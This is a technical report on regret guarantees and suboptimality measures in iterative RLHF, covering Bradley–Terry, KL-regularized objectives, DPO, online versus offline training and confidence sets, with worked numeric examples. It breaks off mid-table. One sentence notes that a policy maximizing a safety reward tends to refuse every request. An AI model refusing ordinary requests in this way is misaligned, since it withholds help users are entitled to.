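# Suboptimality gaps and optimism in preference learning: what regret guarantees say about iterative RLHF

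## Iterative preference training as a bandit problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of which of two responses is better. Developers use it when people can recognize a good answer but nobody can write a formula for one, as with a tactful reply or a readable summary. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the modern method to a 2017 experiment in which people chose between clips of software agents playing Atari games. ChatGPT later made the method famous. By 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer process called post-training, in which developers teach a pretrained model to answer questions by showing it example answers, apply RLHF and related methods, and add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The leading models go through many rounds of this process.

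In iterative RLHF, the model writes pairs of responses, a judge picks the better one in each pair, training shifts the model toward the winners, and the new model writes the next pairs. Developers can therefore choose which responses the judge compares next, which a fixed dataset does not allow. Poor choices waste labels, and labels from people are expensive. How to choose well, and how fast the model can then approach the best behavior available to it, are old questions in bandit theory. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and observes only that option's result.

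### One round of the loop

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at Google DeepMind that trains a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma. The training set holds 200,000 prompts on writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, in batches of 64. The model writes two responses to each prompt, drawing every token (a word or piece of a word) from its five most likely candidates instead of always taking the top one, so that the responses differ and a choice between them is informative. A simulator replaces the human judge. It scores both responses with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, turns the scores into a probability that the first response wins, and draws the winner at random with that probability. In the online version, the algorithm then refits its own reward model (a network that maps a prompt and a response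 to a single score) and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely before moving to the next batch.

The loop runs more slowly with human judges. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic and Meta typically ran it weekly. They showed crowdworkers a fresh model, collected new comparisons and trained again. Meta started Llama 2 from 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout.

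The judge compares responses rather than grading them. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2024) explains that raters struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. The project could not afford human labels during training, so it used a preference model trained on public datasets as the judge. The theory applies to either kind of judge, provided the labels follow the assumed statistical model.

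### The bandit translation

RLHF corresponds directly to the problem set out in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík et al., 2015), which RLHF theorists now borrow. In each round, the learner sees a context but not the table of which action beats which in that context. The learner picks two actions and observes only which one won. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2022) gives an example from web search, in which an engine interleaves the results of two ranking algorithms on one page and counts clicks as votes for one ranking or the other.

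| In RLHF | In the bandit problem | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| prompt | context | x |
| complete response | action | a |
| language model | policy: a probability for each action, given the context | π |
| judge's label | outcome of the duel | y |
| quality that nobody observes directly | reward | r∗(x, a) |

This is a bandit and not a full reinforcement learning problem because nothing carries over from one round to the next. Lambert points out that in the standard setup, prompts come from a dataset, the response to one prompt does not determine the next prompt, and the score applies to the whole response. The bandit framing fits less well for a long conversation or an agent that acts on a computer and sees the consequences. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses a Markov decision process, a broader framework in which each token is a separate action and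 the bandit is the special case with one step.

Language models strain the bandit analogy because they have so many possible responses. Saha and Krishnamurthy's bound grows with the square root of the number of actions, which is harmless for a choice among ten rankings. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Such a bound is useless at that scale, so theorists of RLHF assume that rewards have structure. Xiong and colleagues, for example, take the reward to be a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. A comparison between two responses then gives information about many others.

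### What a comparison reveals

The usual link between the hidden reward and the visible label is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that response a beats response b on prompt x with probability

σ(r∗(x, a) − r∗(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. If response a's reward is higher by 1, the judge prefers it 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. The reward here is whatever score reproduces the frequencies of the judge's choices. Dong and colleagues concede that the model may not capture the complexity of human preference, but defend it as a useful approximation.

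The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of labels can show whether two responses were both excellent or both useless. The added amount may also vary from prompt to prompt, so rewards on different prompts are not comparable either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and shows that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy under the RLHF objective. The ambiguity therefore does not affect the choice of policy. Theorists remove it by convention, for instance by shifting the rewards so that the starting model's average reward is zero on every prompt.

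Developers fit a reward model by looking for the function r that makes the observed labels most probable. This means minimizing the loss −log σ(r(x, a_w) − r(x, a_l)), summed over all comparisons so far, where a_w is the winner and a_l is the loser.

### The objective and its solution

Once there is a reward estimate, the obvious next step would be to train the model to produce the highest-scoring response every time. In practice this goes wrong. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward for safety, whose maximizer tends to refuse every request. The estimate is also reliable only for responses similar to those that the judge has compared. RLHF therefore penalizes departure from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training. The value of a policy is

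J(π) = E[r∗(x, a)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that π gives. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses of π; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The weight β sets the price of moving away. Notation varies: Xiong and colleagues and Dong and colleagues write η for this weight, while other papers write η for its inverse, 1/β.

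This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt the best policy is

π∗(a|x) = π_ref(a|x)·exp(r∗(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute r∗ = β·log(π∗/π_ref) + β·log Z into the objective. For a single prompt it becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π∗). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when π = π∗.

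The solution reweights the reference policy toward responses with higher reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, and the reference policy favors A.

| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 0.5) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.18 |
| optimal, β = 1 | 56% | 33% | 11% | 0.27 |
| optimal, β = 0.25 | 13% | 35% | 52% | 0.69 |
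| optimal, β = 0.1 | 0.1% | 3% | 97% | 0.98 |

The policy hardly moves at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it almost always picks C, though never with certainty. If the reference policy gave a fourth response probability zero, that response would keep probability zero at every β, however high its reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) makes the general point that alignment of this kind reweights responses the base model already supports. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can multiply or divide a response's reference probability by at most exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

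### Direct preference optimization

The formula for π∗ can be inverted to recover the reward for which a given policy is optimal: r(x, a) = β·log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β·log Z(x). Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. In the row for β = 0.25 above, response C has risen from 5% to 52% and A has fallen from 70% to 13%. Their log-ratios differ by 4, and 0.25 × 4 gives the true reward difference of 1.

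Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization (DPO) on this cancellation. They put the log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a separate reward model and train the language model itself to minimize

−log σ( β·log[π(a_w|x)/π_ref(a_w|x)] − β·log[π(a_l|x)/π_ref(a_l|x)] ).

Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy's implied reward ranks incorrectly. Exact optimization gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then solving the KL-regularized objective.

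In practice, optimization is inexact, and the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the winning and losing responses. Lambert describes a common side effect: both responses become less probable, the loser more so, and the lost probability may go to responses that appear in no comparison. Lambert also reports that DPO does slightly worse than reinforcement learning with a reward model in head-to-head studies, though developers use it widely because it is simple. Asghari and colleagues tried versions of their pipeline without a reward model and could not make them competitive. DPO appeals to theorists partly because they have only the policy to analyze.

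### Offline, iterative and online training

RLHF methods differ in how often they update the model that writes the responses to match the model in training. Offline training never does this, because developers collect all the comparisons in advance, on responses from the initial model or from other models. Dong and colleagues explain that this is risky because comparisons between the initial model's responses provide little information about responses that it would almost never have written. Training can make such responses much more likely. In Anthropic's early experiments, it raised the probability of the model's responses, relative to the initial model, by an average factor of more than e^25, or about 70 billion.

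Iterative training refreshes the data in large batches. In what Asghari and colleagues call periodic RLHF, the current model answers 25,600 prompts, then the reward model and the policy both train again from their starting points on all the data collected so far. Fully online training updates both after every batch of 64. Xie and colleagues similarly distinguish Iterative DPO, which uses many pairs per update, from Online DPO, which uses one.

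Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied s, the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that generates responses. Offline training is s = ∞ and online training is s = 1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO at several settings of s. On the Math500 problem set, accuracy went from 47.4% before training to 53.7% offline, 58.9% at s = 100 and 58.7% online. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's responses to a baseline's, the win rate went from 27.3% to 53.2% offline, 81.6% at s = 10 and 83.1% online. Occasional refreshes gave most of the improvement over offline training, and refreshing at every step added little. This is convenient for the theory, since many proofs assume one comparison per update, and nobody trains a large model that way with human judges.

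The theory keeps the reference policy π_ref fixed for the whole run, but some practitioners replace it after each iteration with the latest model. Xiong and colleagues note that the penalty then limits only how far the model moves in each iteration, so over many iterations the procedure in effect optimizes reward without a penalty. Asghari and colleagues penalize distance from a running average of the model's recent parameters. By the same reasoning, their loop does not quite solve the problem that the theorems describe.

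### Exploration, and what a regret guarantee is

Suppose someone owns thirty bags of coffee, brews two cups every morning and records only which one tasted better. After a month, two bags stand out. Brewing those two again ensures decent coffee but teaches almost nothing. An untried bag may taste bad, but opening it is the only way to find out whether it holds the best coffee. Using what one already knows is exploitation, and trying a less certain option to learn more is exploration. Whether the coffee is served with milk that day is the context.

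An RLHF loop that samples both responses from its current policy explores only by chance, which Xie and colleagues call passive exploration. If the best response to a prompt has probability one in a million, then 10,000 comparisons on that prompt have about a 2% chance of including it, and without a label for it, training has no signal to make it more likely. One remedy is optimism, which means favoring options that are uncertain but could be good. Xiong and colleagues use one policy to give the best response it can on current evidence and a second to supply the comparison response that should be most informative.

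Regret is the running cost of not having known the best policy from the start. In the coffee example it is the total, over all mornings, of how much worse the coffee was than the best bag would have been. In RLHF it is the sum over rounds of J(π∗) − J(π_t), where π_t is the policy in round t. A regret guarantee is a theorem that bounds this sum under listed assumptions. Wu and colleagues prove one for a loop without optimism, in which one response comes from the policy that fits the current estimate and the other from the reference policy. They assume that the learner searches a finite set of N candidate preference models and that the true one is among them. Then, for any small δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T rounds is at most a constant times

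exp(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ).

The eluder dimension d of the candidate set measures how often a learner that has fitted all past data can still be wrong about new data. The probability is over the randomness in the prompts, the policies' responses and the judge's choices in close comparisons. The set of candidates here is more general than Bradley–Terry, and regret is defined more generally to match, but Wu and colleagues obtain the same growth in T for Bradley–Terry rewards.

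The growth rate in T is the first thing to look at in such a bound. If regret grows like √T, the average shortfall per round is around 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million, leaving constants aside. If it grows like log T, the average is already below 0.001 after 10,000 rounds. But large constants can cancel the benefit of slow growth. At β = 0.1, the factor exp(1/β) is about 22,000. Since the shortfall in any one round is at most of order one, the bound is uninformative until the loop has run for many more rounds than that. The bound also covers the worst case the assumptions allow, so a loop may do far better than its bound on an actual task.

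The bound also depends on how the shortfall is defined. Kang analyzes nearly the same loop as Wu and colleagues but evaluates only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. If we also assume that the best response beats every other by some minimum amount, total regret under this measure stays below a constant however long the loop runs, whereas the bound under Wu and colleagues' measure grows with log T.

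## How the suboptimality of a policy is measured

A suboptimality gap is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one, but "value" may mean reward, reward minus the KL penalty, or the chance of winning a comparison. Papers also differ in whether they average the gap over prompts or use the gap on the worst prompt, and in whether they score only the final policy or every policy used during training. The same model can therefore be nearly optimal by one measure and poor by another.

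For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, good, fair and poor, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and β = 0.5. After some training, the learner estimates the rewards as 0.6, 0.7 and 0, so it wrongly ranks the fair response above the good one. Applying the formula for the optimal policy to the true rewards gives π∗, and applying it to the estimates gives the learned policy π̂.

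| Policy | Good | Fair | Poor | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference, π_ref | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.250 | 0 |
| optimal, π∗ | 34.3% | 37.9% | 27.9% | 0.532 | 0.297 |
| learned, π̂ | 15.5% | 56.6% | 27.9% | 0.438 | 0.213 |

### Reward with and without the KL penalty

The unregularized reward gap is

E[r∗(x, a∗(x)) − r∗(x, a)], with a drawn from π̂,

where a∗(x) is the response with the highest reward. It answers the question of how much reward users lose because the model does not always give the best response. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, judge their final policy this way. In the example the best response is worth 1 and the learned policy averages 0.438, so the gap is 0.562.

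Wu et al. and Xie et al. use the KL-regularized gap, J(π∗) − J(π̂), which measures how far the policy is from the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference. Here J(π∗) is 0.384 and J(π̂) is 0.331, so the gap is 0.053, less than a tenth of the unregularized gap.

This gap has a second form. The derivation of π∗ showed that J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π∗) for a single prompt. Since J(π∗) = β·log Z, subtraction leaves

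J(π∗) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π∗),

averaged over prompts. Kang states the identity for policies of the same form as π∗, with an estimated reward in place of the true one, but the algebra works for any policy that avoids responses the reference excludes. In the example KL(π̂‖π∗) is 0.106, and half of that is 0.053.

The KL-regularized gap measures distance from π∗, whose average reward of 0.532 is itself 0.468 short of the best response. The KL penalty therefore accounts for 0.468 of the learned policy's 0.562 shortfall, and errors in the estimate account for only about 0.095. The regularized gap is smaller than that by 0.042 because π̂ stayed nearer to the reference than π∗ did. The regularized gap can be small even when the loss in reward is large. A policy that never gave the good response, and divided its probability between fair and poor in the same ratio as π∗, would have a KL-regularized gap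 of 0.21 but an average reward 0.71 below that of the best response.

Xie and colleagues note that for small enough β, a bound on the regularized gap also yields a bound on the unregularized one. To see how, consider the policy that always gives the best response. Its reward is its regularized value plus β·log(1/π_ref(a∗)), the penalty it pays. The regularized value cannot exceed J(π∗), and the average reward of π̂ cannot be less than J(π̂). Therefore

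unregularized gap ≤ KL-regularized gap + β·log(1/π_ref(a∗)).

At β = 0.5 the last term is 1.15 in the example, which is uninformative because no policy here can lose more than 1. At β = 0.05 it falls to 0.115. The term is harder to make small when responses are long. If the reference policy gives the best response with probability 10^−40, the term is still 0.92 at β = 0.01. Chen and colleagues control a similar term in their bound by letting β shrink faster than 1/√T as the number of rounds T grows.

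### Scoring only the top-ranked response

Kang gives the name temperature-zero regret to the measure that scores only the top-ranked response. For one fitted reward it is

E[r∗(x, a∗(x)) − r∗(x, â(x))],

where â(x) maximizes the estimate. The learner in the example ranks the fair response first, so its temperature-zero gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Kang's argument for the measure is that developers often use a reward model to choose among outputs, and for that purpose only the identity of the winner matters.

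The name refers to the limit of the formula for π∗ as β goes to zero, not to the common practice of decoding a language model at temperature zero, which takes the most likely token at each step. A policy's most probable response may not be the one with the highest reward. In the example, even π∗ gives the fair response most often, at 37.9%, because the reference policy favored it. Finding â(x) requires searching all responses with the reward model, or approximating that search by sampling many responses and keeping the one that scores highest. A developer who only samples from the trained model gets the average reward under π̂, which includes the poor responses.

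Kang ran a simulation with six possible responses and 200 rounds of comparisons. The temperature-zero gap fell to nearly zero well before round 100, even though the policy that collected the comparisons kept choosing at random.

### Lost win probability

Preference regret replaces reward with the chance of winning. Chen and colleagues define its per-round term as

E[P(a∗ beats b) − P(a beats b)],

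where a comes from the learned policy and b from a separate policy called the sampler. It asks how many comparisons against this particular opponent the policy loses that the best response would have won. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adopt the same measure. With the reference policy as opponent, the good response in the example wins 67.5% of the time and π̂ wins 54.5%, a preference regret of 0.130. The choice of comparator matters. π∗ wins only 56.7%, and measured against π∗ the regret would be 0.022.

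Of these measures, preference regret is the closest to what experimenters report, because one of its two terms is the policy's win rate against a baseline. The other term is the win rate of the best possible policy, which nobody knows for a real language model.

Win rates also saturate. Suppose the best response has a reward of 10, a mediocre one has 6, and the sampler's response always has 0. The best response wins 99.995% of comparisons and the mediocre one 99.75%, so losing 4 in reward lowers the win probability by only 0.0024. Against a sampler whose response has a reward of 6, the same loss lowers it by 0.48. Chen and colleagues prove that when the policy's response beats the sampler's by at most 1 in reward, the reward gap is at most 20·R_max times the preference gap, where R_max is the range of rewards. Otherwise the factor can grow exponentially with R_max. They also saw the effect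 in an experiment on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. After two iterations, a version trained on comparisons between its own responses and a version trained on comparisons with the reference model's responses both beat the base model about 87% of the time, but their average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09, respectively.

The table below shows how the four measures respond when the learner in the example halves its errors, and then removes them.

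| Measure | Estimates 0.6, 0.7, 0 | Estimates 0.8, 0.6, 0 | Exact: 1, 0.5, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized gap | 0.053 | 0.015 | 0 |
| unregularized reward gap | 0.562 | 0.525 | 0.468 |
| temperature-zero gap | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| preference regret against π_ref | 0.130 | 0.122 | 0.109 |

The temperature-zero gap drops from 0.5 to zero as soon as the ranking is correct, even though the estimates are still inaccurate. The KL-regularized gap shrinks steadily and reaches zero only when the whole distribution is correct. The unregularized gap barely changes because most of it comes from the KL penalty, and learning at fixed β can't remove that part. Preference regret follows the unregularized gap on a smaller scale, since a difference in reward changes a Bradley–Terry win probability by at most a quarter of that difference.

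The right measure depends on how the developer will use the result and whether the reference policy has good qualities that the reward doesn't capture. A theorem about one measure does not necessarily apply to another.

### Which responses count toward regret

Cumulative regret, the sum of the gaps over all rounds, leaves one choice open. Each round uses two responses, and papers differ over which to charge for. The classical rule charges the average of the two:

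Σ_t [ r∗(x_t, a∗) − (r∗(x_t, a_t) + r∗(x_t, b_t))/2 ].

*Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) uses this form. An older form uses win probabilities and equals [P(a∗ beats a_t) + P(a∗ beats b_t) − 1]/2 per round. Saha shows that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the older quantity is between about one eleventh and one half of the newer one, so both grow at the same rate.

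Counting the suboptimality of both responses makes the problem harder. Regret stops growing only when the learner compares the best response with itself, but the label is then random and gives no information. Saha points out that an ordinary bandit algorithm that treats a win as a reward would settle on pairing the best response with the worst, because that pair has the most certain winner. Its regret would then grow in proportion to T.

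Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, count only the suboptimality of the first response. They reason that a user shown several candidates will pick the best, so the others do no harm. The argument is a little loose, because their formula counts the first response whether or not the user picked it. Leaving out the second response does allow the algorithm to use it for exploration, and their algorithm chooses it uniformly at random.

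Wu and colleagues also count only the first policy, although the reference policy supplies the second response in every round. If they counted both, the example would add 0.067 per round to the regret in KL-regularized value even after the learner had found π∗ exactly, or 670 over 10,000 rounds. The same loop therefore has logarithmic regret when only the first policy is counted and linear regret when both are.

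*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses different measures for deployment and training. In deployment, users see both responses and both should be good, so the paper uses cumulative regret, counting the average of the two responses' gaps in each round. In training, it measures only the final policy's gap, averaged over prompts. Labelers are paid the same whether the responses are good or bad, so a bad response is the better choice if it is more informative. The training algorithm therefore queries the pair it is most uncertain about, regardless of quality. It might incur a large gap in every round and still end with an excellent policy.

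Cumulative regret is the natural measure for a chatbot that learns from its own users, because they encounter every intermediate model. It is stricter than necessary for a training loop run inside a laboratory, because the laboratory does not release every intermediate model.

### From a regret bound to a final policy

A regret bound is still useful to a developer who cares only about the final model. If the total regret after T rounds is at most C√T, the T policies have an average gap of at most C/√T. Online-to-batch conversion turns this into a bound for a single policy, a mixture that answers each prompt with one of the T policies picked uniformly at random. The mixture's unregularized gap equals the average of the T policies' gaps. Its KL-regularized gap is no larger than the average, because KL divergence is convex, so the penalty on a mixture never exceeds the average penalty.

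Running C²/ε² rounds guarantees a gap of at most ε. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that means a million comparisons.

The algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyze returns this mixture. In practice, developers ship one model, usually the last, and a bound on the sum of the gaps does not guarantee that the last policy's gap is small. That gap could be as large as the whole regret if the gaps in all other rounds were zero. Developers could instead draw the stopping round at random before training starts and ship the policy from that round, whose expected gap equals the average gap over all rounds. Zhang and colleagues bound the sum but have their algorithm return the last policy, and without a further argument that bound does not apply to the last policy alone. Li and colleagues average the reward estimates from all rounds, choose the best response under that average, and bound the resulting policy's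 gap directly.

No conversion runs the other way, since a small final gap is compatible with any amount of regret during training.

### The average prompt and the worst prompt

All the formulas so far average over prompts. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, take the maximum instead:

max over x of [ r∗(x, a∗(x)) − r∗(x, π̂(x)) ].

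The worst-case suboptimality gap measures how far the model falls short of optimal on the prompt it handles worst. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure with a neural network as the reward model. A small worst-case gap implies a small average gap, but a construction by Das and colleagues shows that the worst-case gap can be large even when the average gap is small.

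One example has N prompts with two responses each. On every prompt, the first response has a reward higher by log(N − 1). The reward is a weighted sum of two features, and the difference between the two responses' features is the same on every prompt except one. The learner labels T prompts chosen uniformly at random, with T much smaller than N, and fits the reward by maximum likelihood. With probability at least 1 − 2T/N, it never draws the exceptional prompt and the better response wins every comparison. The fitted reward then puts all its weight on the feature that separates the responses to the other prompts, so it ranks the responses correctly on every prompt except the exceptional one.

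For N = 10,000 and T = 100 this happens at least 98% of the time. The worst gap is then 9.2 and the average gap is 0.0009. Das and colleagues conclude that uniform sampling of prompts is not good enough, though by the average measure the learner did almost perfectly. The example shows that uniform sampling can miss a rare prompt entirely. That may not matter much if the prompt is a request for a poem, but it would if the prompt is a question about a drug overdose.

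When prompts arrive at random, online-to-batch conversion turns a regret bound into a bound on the average gap for prompts drawn from the same source. This bound gives no protection on a prompt that almost never comes up, and it does not cover a change in the mix of prompts after release. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) contains an extreme case of a mismatch between training and test data. All the comparisons involve responses that differ in one feature, and the final test involves responses that differ only in another. The labels carry no information about the weight of the second feature, so any choice the learner makes is wrong under one of the two possible rewards, however many labels it has.

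### Preferences that no reward explains

A judge's preferences are sometimes cyclic. Suppose response A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. No assignment of rewards reproduces this pattern, and there is no Condorcet winner, a response that beats each of the others more than half the time. "The best response" is then undefined, and so are the gaps defined from it.

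Theorists turn the problem into a game between two policies. The payoff to the first is its win probability, less its own KL penalty and plus its opponent's:

V(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π′‖π_ref).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Since both players face the same situation, some policy is in equilibrium with itself. Played against itself it wins half the time and the penalties cancel, so the value of the game is 1/2. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, accordingly define the gap of a policy as

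1/2 − min over π′ of V(π̂, π′).

The suboptimality gap measures how badly a policy could lose to the opponent that beats it most often. If we ignore the penalty for simplicity, the gap is 0.5 minus the policy's win rate against that opponent. In the circular example, a policy that always answers A loses to C 70% of the time, so its gap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, so its gap is zero. Both policies win 50% on average against an opponent who picks at random, so an average win rate would not distinguish them.

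When a reward exists, the unpenalized equilibrium is to always give the best response. In the example with good, fair and poor responses, an opponent that always gives the good one beats π̂ in 63.4% of comparisons, so the gap is 0.134.

Lee and colleagues define one regret that adds the gaps of both players' policies and another that counts only the first player's gap. According to them, the bound of Wu and colleagues holds only for the second kind.

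### Margins and bounds

Some papers use "gap" for a property of the problem rather than the shortfall of a policy. Ji and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d²/Δ, where d is the number of features and Δ, the minimal sub-optimality gap, is the smallest nonzero difference in reward between the best response and any other, over all prompts. In this report, Δ is called the margin. Training cannot change it, and a larger margin gives a smaller regret bound because clear differences are easier to learn. A reader who mistakes Δ for the learned model's shortfall would wrongly take a larger Δ to mean a worse model. Kang also assumes a positive margin, under the name "reward gap".

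In temperature-zero regret, the gap is related to the margin. On a single prompt, the gap is zero if the top-ranked response is the best one, and at least as large as the margin otherwise. In the worked example, the margin is 0.5, and the learner's temperature-zero gap was also 0.5 when it ranked the fair response first.

The theorems only give upper bounds on the gap, so an algorithm with a smaller bound may still end up with a worse policy. In Saha's paper, one algorithm has a regret bound of order d√T. Another has a bound of order √(dT), which matches the best possible rate and is smaller by a factor of ten when there are 100 features. Saha nevertheless reports that the first "often works better in practice".

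Li and colleagues trained reward models on 6,400 comparisons from real data. Random selection reached 69.5% accuracy and the active method of Das and colleagues reached 69.8%, a difference within the variation between runs. Das and colleagues proved that the worst gap may never shrink under random selection. The experiment does not contradict this proof, which uses a different measure of success and concerns a problem built to make random selection fail.

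A regret bound can also improve without any change to the algorithm or its performance. Lee and colleagues remove the factor exponential in 1/β from the bound for greedy sampling, the rule that Wu and colleagues had studied, by assuming that the responses vary enough in their features. Zhang and colleagues make their bound depend on how well the comparisons collected so far cover the feature space, so it can fall below a worst-case bound when the task is easy.

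## Estimating rewards from pairwise comparisons

Apart from the effect of the KL penalty, a policy falls short of the best one because its reward estimate is wrong, so a regret proof starts by bounding the error in that estimate. The bound must vary across the reward function, because the error depends on which answers were compared. After a thousand comparisons between polite and rude answers, a learner can estimate the value of politeness fairly well but may have no information about the value of accuracy.

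### Fitting a linear reward

Most of the theory assumes a linear reward,

r(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩,

where φ(x, a) is a known list of d features of the response, θ is an unknown list of d weights, and the brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, explain that for a language model φ usually comes from removing the last layer of the pretrained network. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, the revised version of their pipeline paper, do this with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and get d = 4,096.

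Write z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) for the difference between the features of two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model the first response wins with probability σ(⟨θ, z⟩). If y_s is 1 when the first response wins comparison s and 0 when it loses, the log-likelihood of the labels is

ℓ(θ) = Σ_s [ y_s·log σ(⟨θ, z_s⟩) + (1 − y_s)·log(1 − σ(⟨θ, z_s⟩)) ].

The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ makes this sum as large as possible. The function is concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a false peak. At the peak the derivative is zero:

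Σ_s (y_s − σ(⟨θ̂, z_s⟩))·z_s = 0.

The maximum-likelihood fit makes the predicted wins match the observed wins along every feature. If a judge compares the same two responses 100 times and the first wins 73 times, the fitted reward difference is log(73/27), or 0.99. If the first wins all 100, no finite estimate exists, because a larger difference always makes the labels slightly more probable. Theorists avoid this by capping the length of the parameter vector θ at some B or by subtracting a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² from the log-likelihood.

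Some labelers rank several responses at once. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and OpenAI fitted InstructGPT's reward model by treating such pairs as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that the estimate from this method converges to the true weights, but that maximizing the probability of the whole ranking gives an estimate with lower variance when there is plenty of data. Their error bound for the whole-ranking estimator has an extra factor of K² for rankings of K responses, which they attribute to a loose analysis.

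### How far off the estimate can be

The bound depends on a matrix that records which comparisons the judge has made:

V = λI + Σ_s z_s z_sᵀ.

For any feature difference z, the quantity ‖z‖ in the norm of V⁻¹, meaning √(zᵀV⁻¹z), is small if many past comparisons point in the direction of z and large if few do. The error of the estimated reward difference then satisfies

|⟨θ̂ − θ∗, z⟩| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ∗‖_V · ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ width · ‖z‖_{V⁻¹}.

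The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz and holds for any vectors. The second holds whenever θ∗ lies in a confidence set, here the ellipsoid of all θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_V at most the width. By the theorem, θ∗ lies in this set with probability at least 1 − δ.

Two things determine the width. At the true weights, the derivative of the log-likelihood is pure noise with mean zero, and its size in the V⁻¹ norm is about √d however many comparisons there are. This noise pushes the estimate away from θ∗, and the curvature of the likelihood pulls it back. The curvature is at least V times the smallest slope that σ can have over the possible reward differences. The width is therefore of order

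√(d + log(1/δ)) / (smallest slope),

plus a term for the penalty λ. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of this form for comparisons fixed in advance. In iterative RLHF, earlier labels influence which pairs come next, and the bound must hold in every round. Saha proves a version that allows for this. It costs a factor of log t on d under the square root, and the learner must begin with random duels until every direction has some data.

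V does not contain the labels. A developer can therefore compute how uncertain a comparison is before paying anyone to judge it.

*Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) replaces the ellipsoid with a confidence set containing every θ whose log-loss is close to that of the best fit. This set is still convex, and it follows the shape of the likelihood, which is often lopsided.

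Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which ignoring the confidence set and picking the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the fixed dataset. If the learner first subtracts the uncertainty from each fitted reward, the loss shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. An optimistic online learner adds the uncertainty instead, because it can collect a label and correct an overestimate.

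### A direction that nobody compares

Suppose each response has two features, detail and warmth. The judge labels 100 pairs that differ by 1 in detail and not in warmth, so z = (1, 0) for every pair. With λ = 1, V is a diagonal matrix with entries 101 and 1. The table gives the V⁻¹ norm of z for three kinds of new pair.

| Data so far | differs in detail, (1, 0) | differs in warmth, (0, 1) | differs in both, (1, 1) |
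|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
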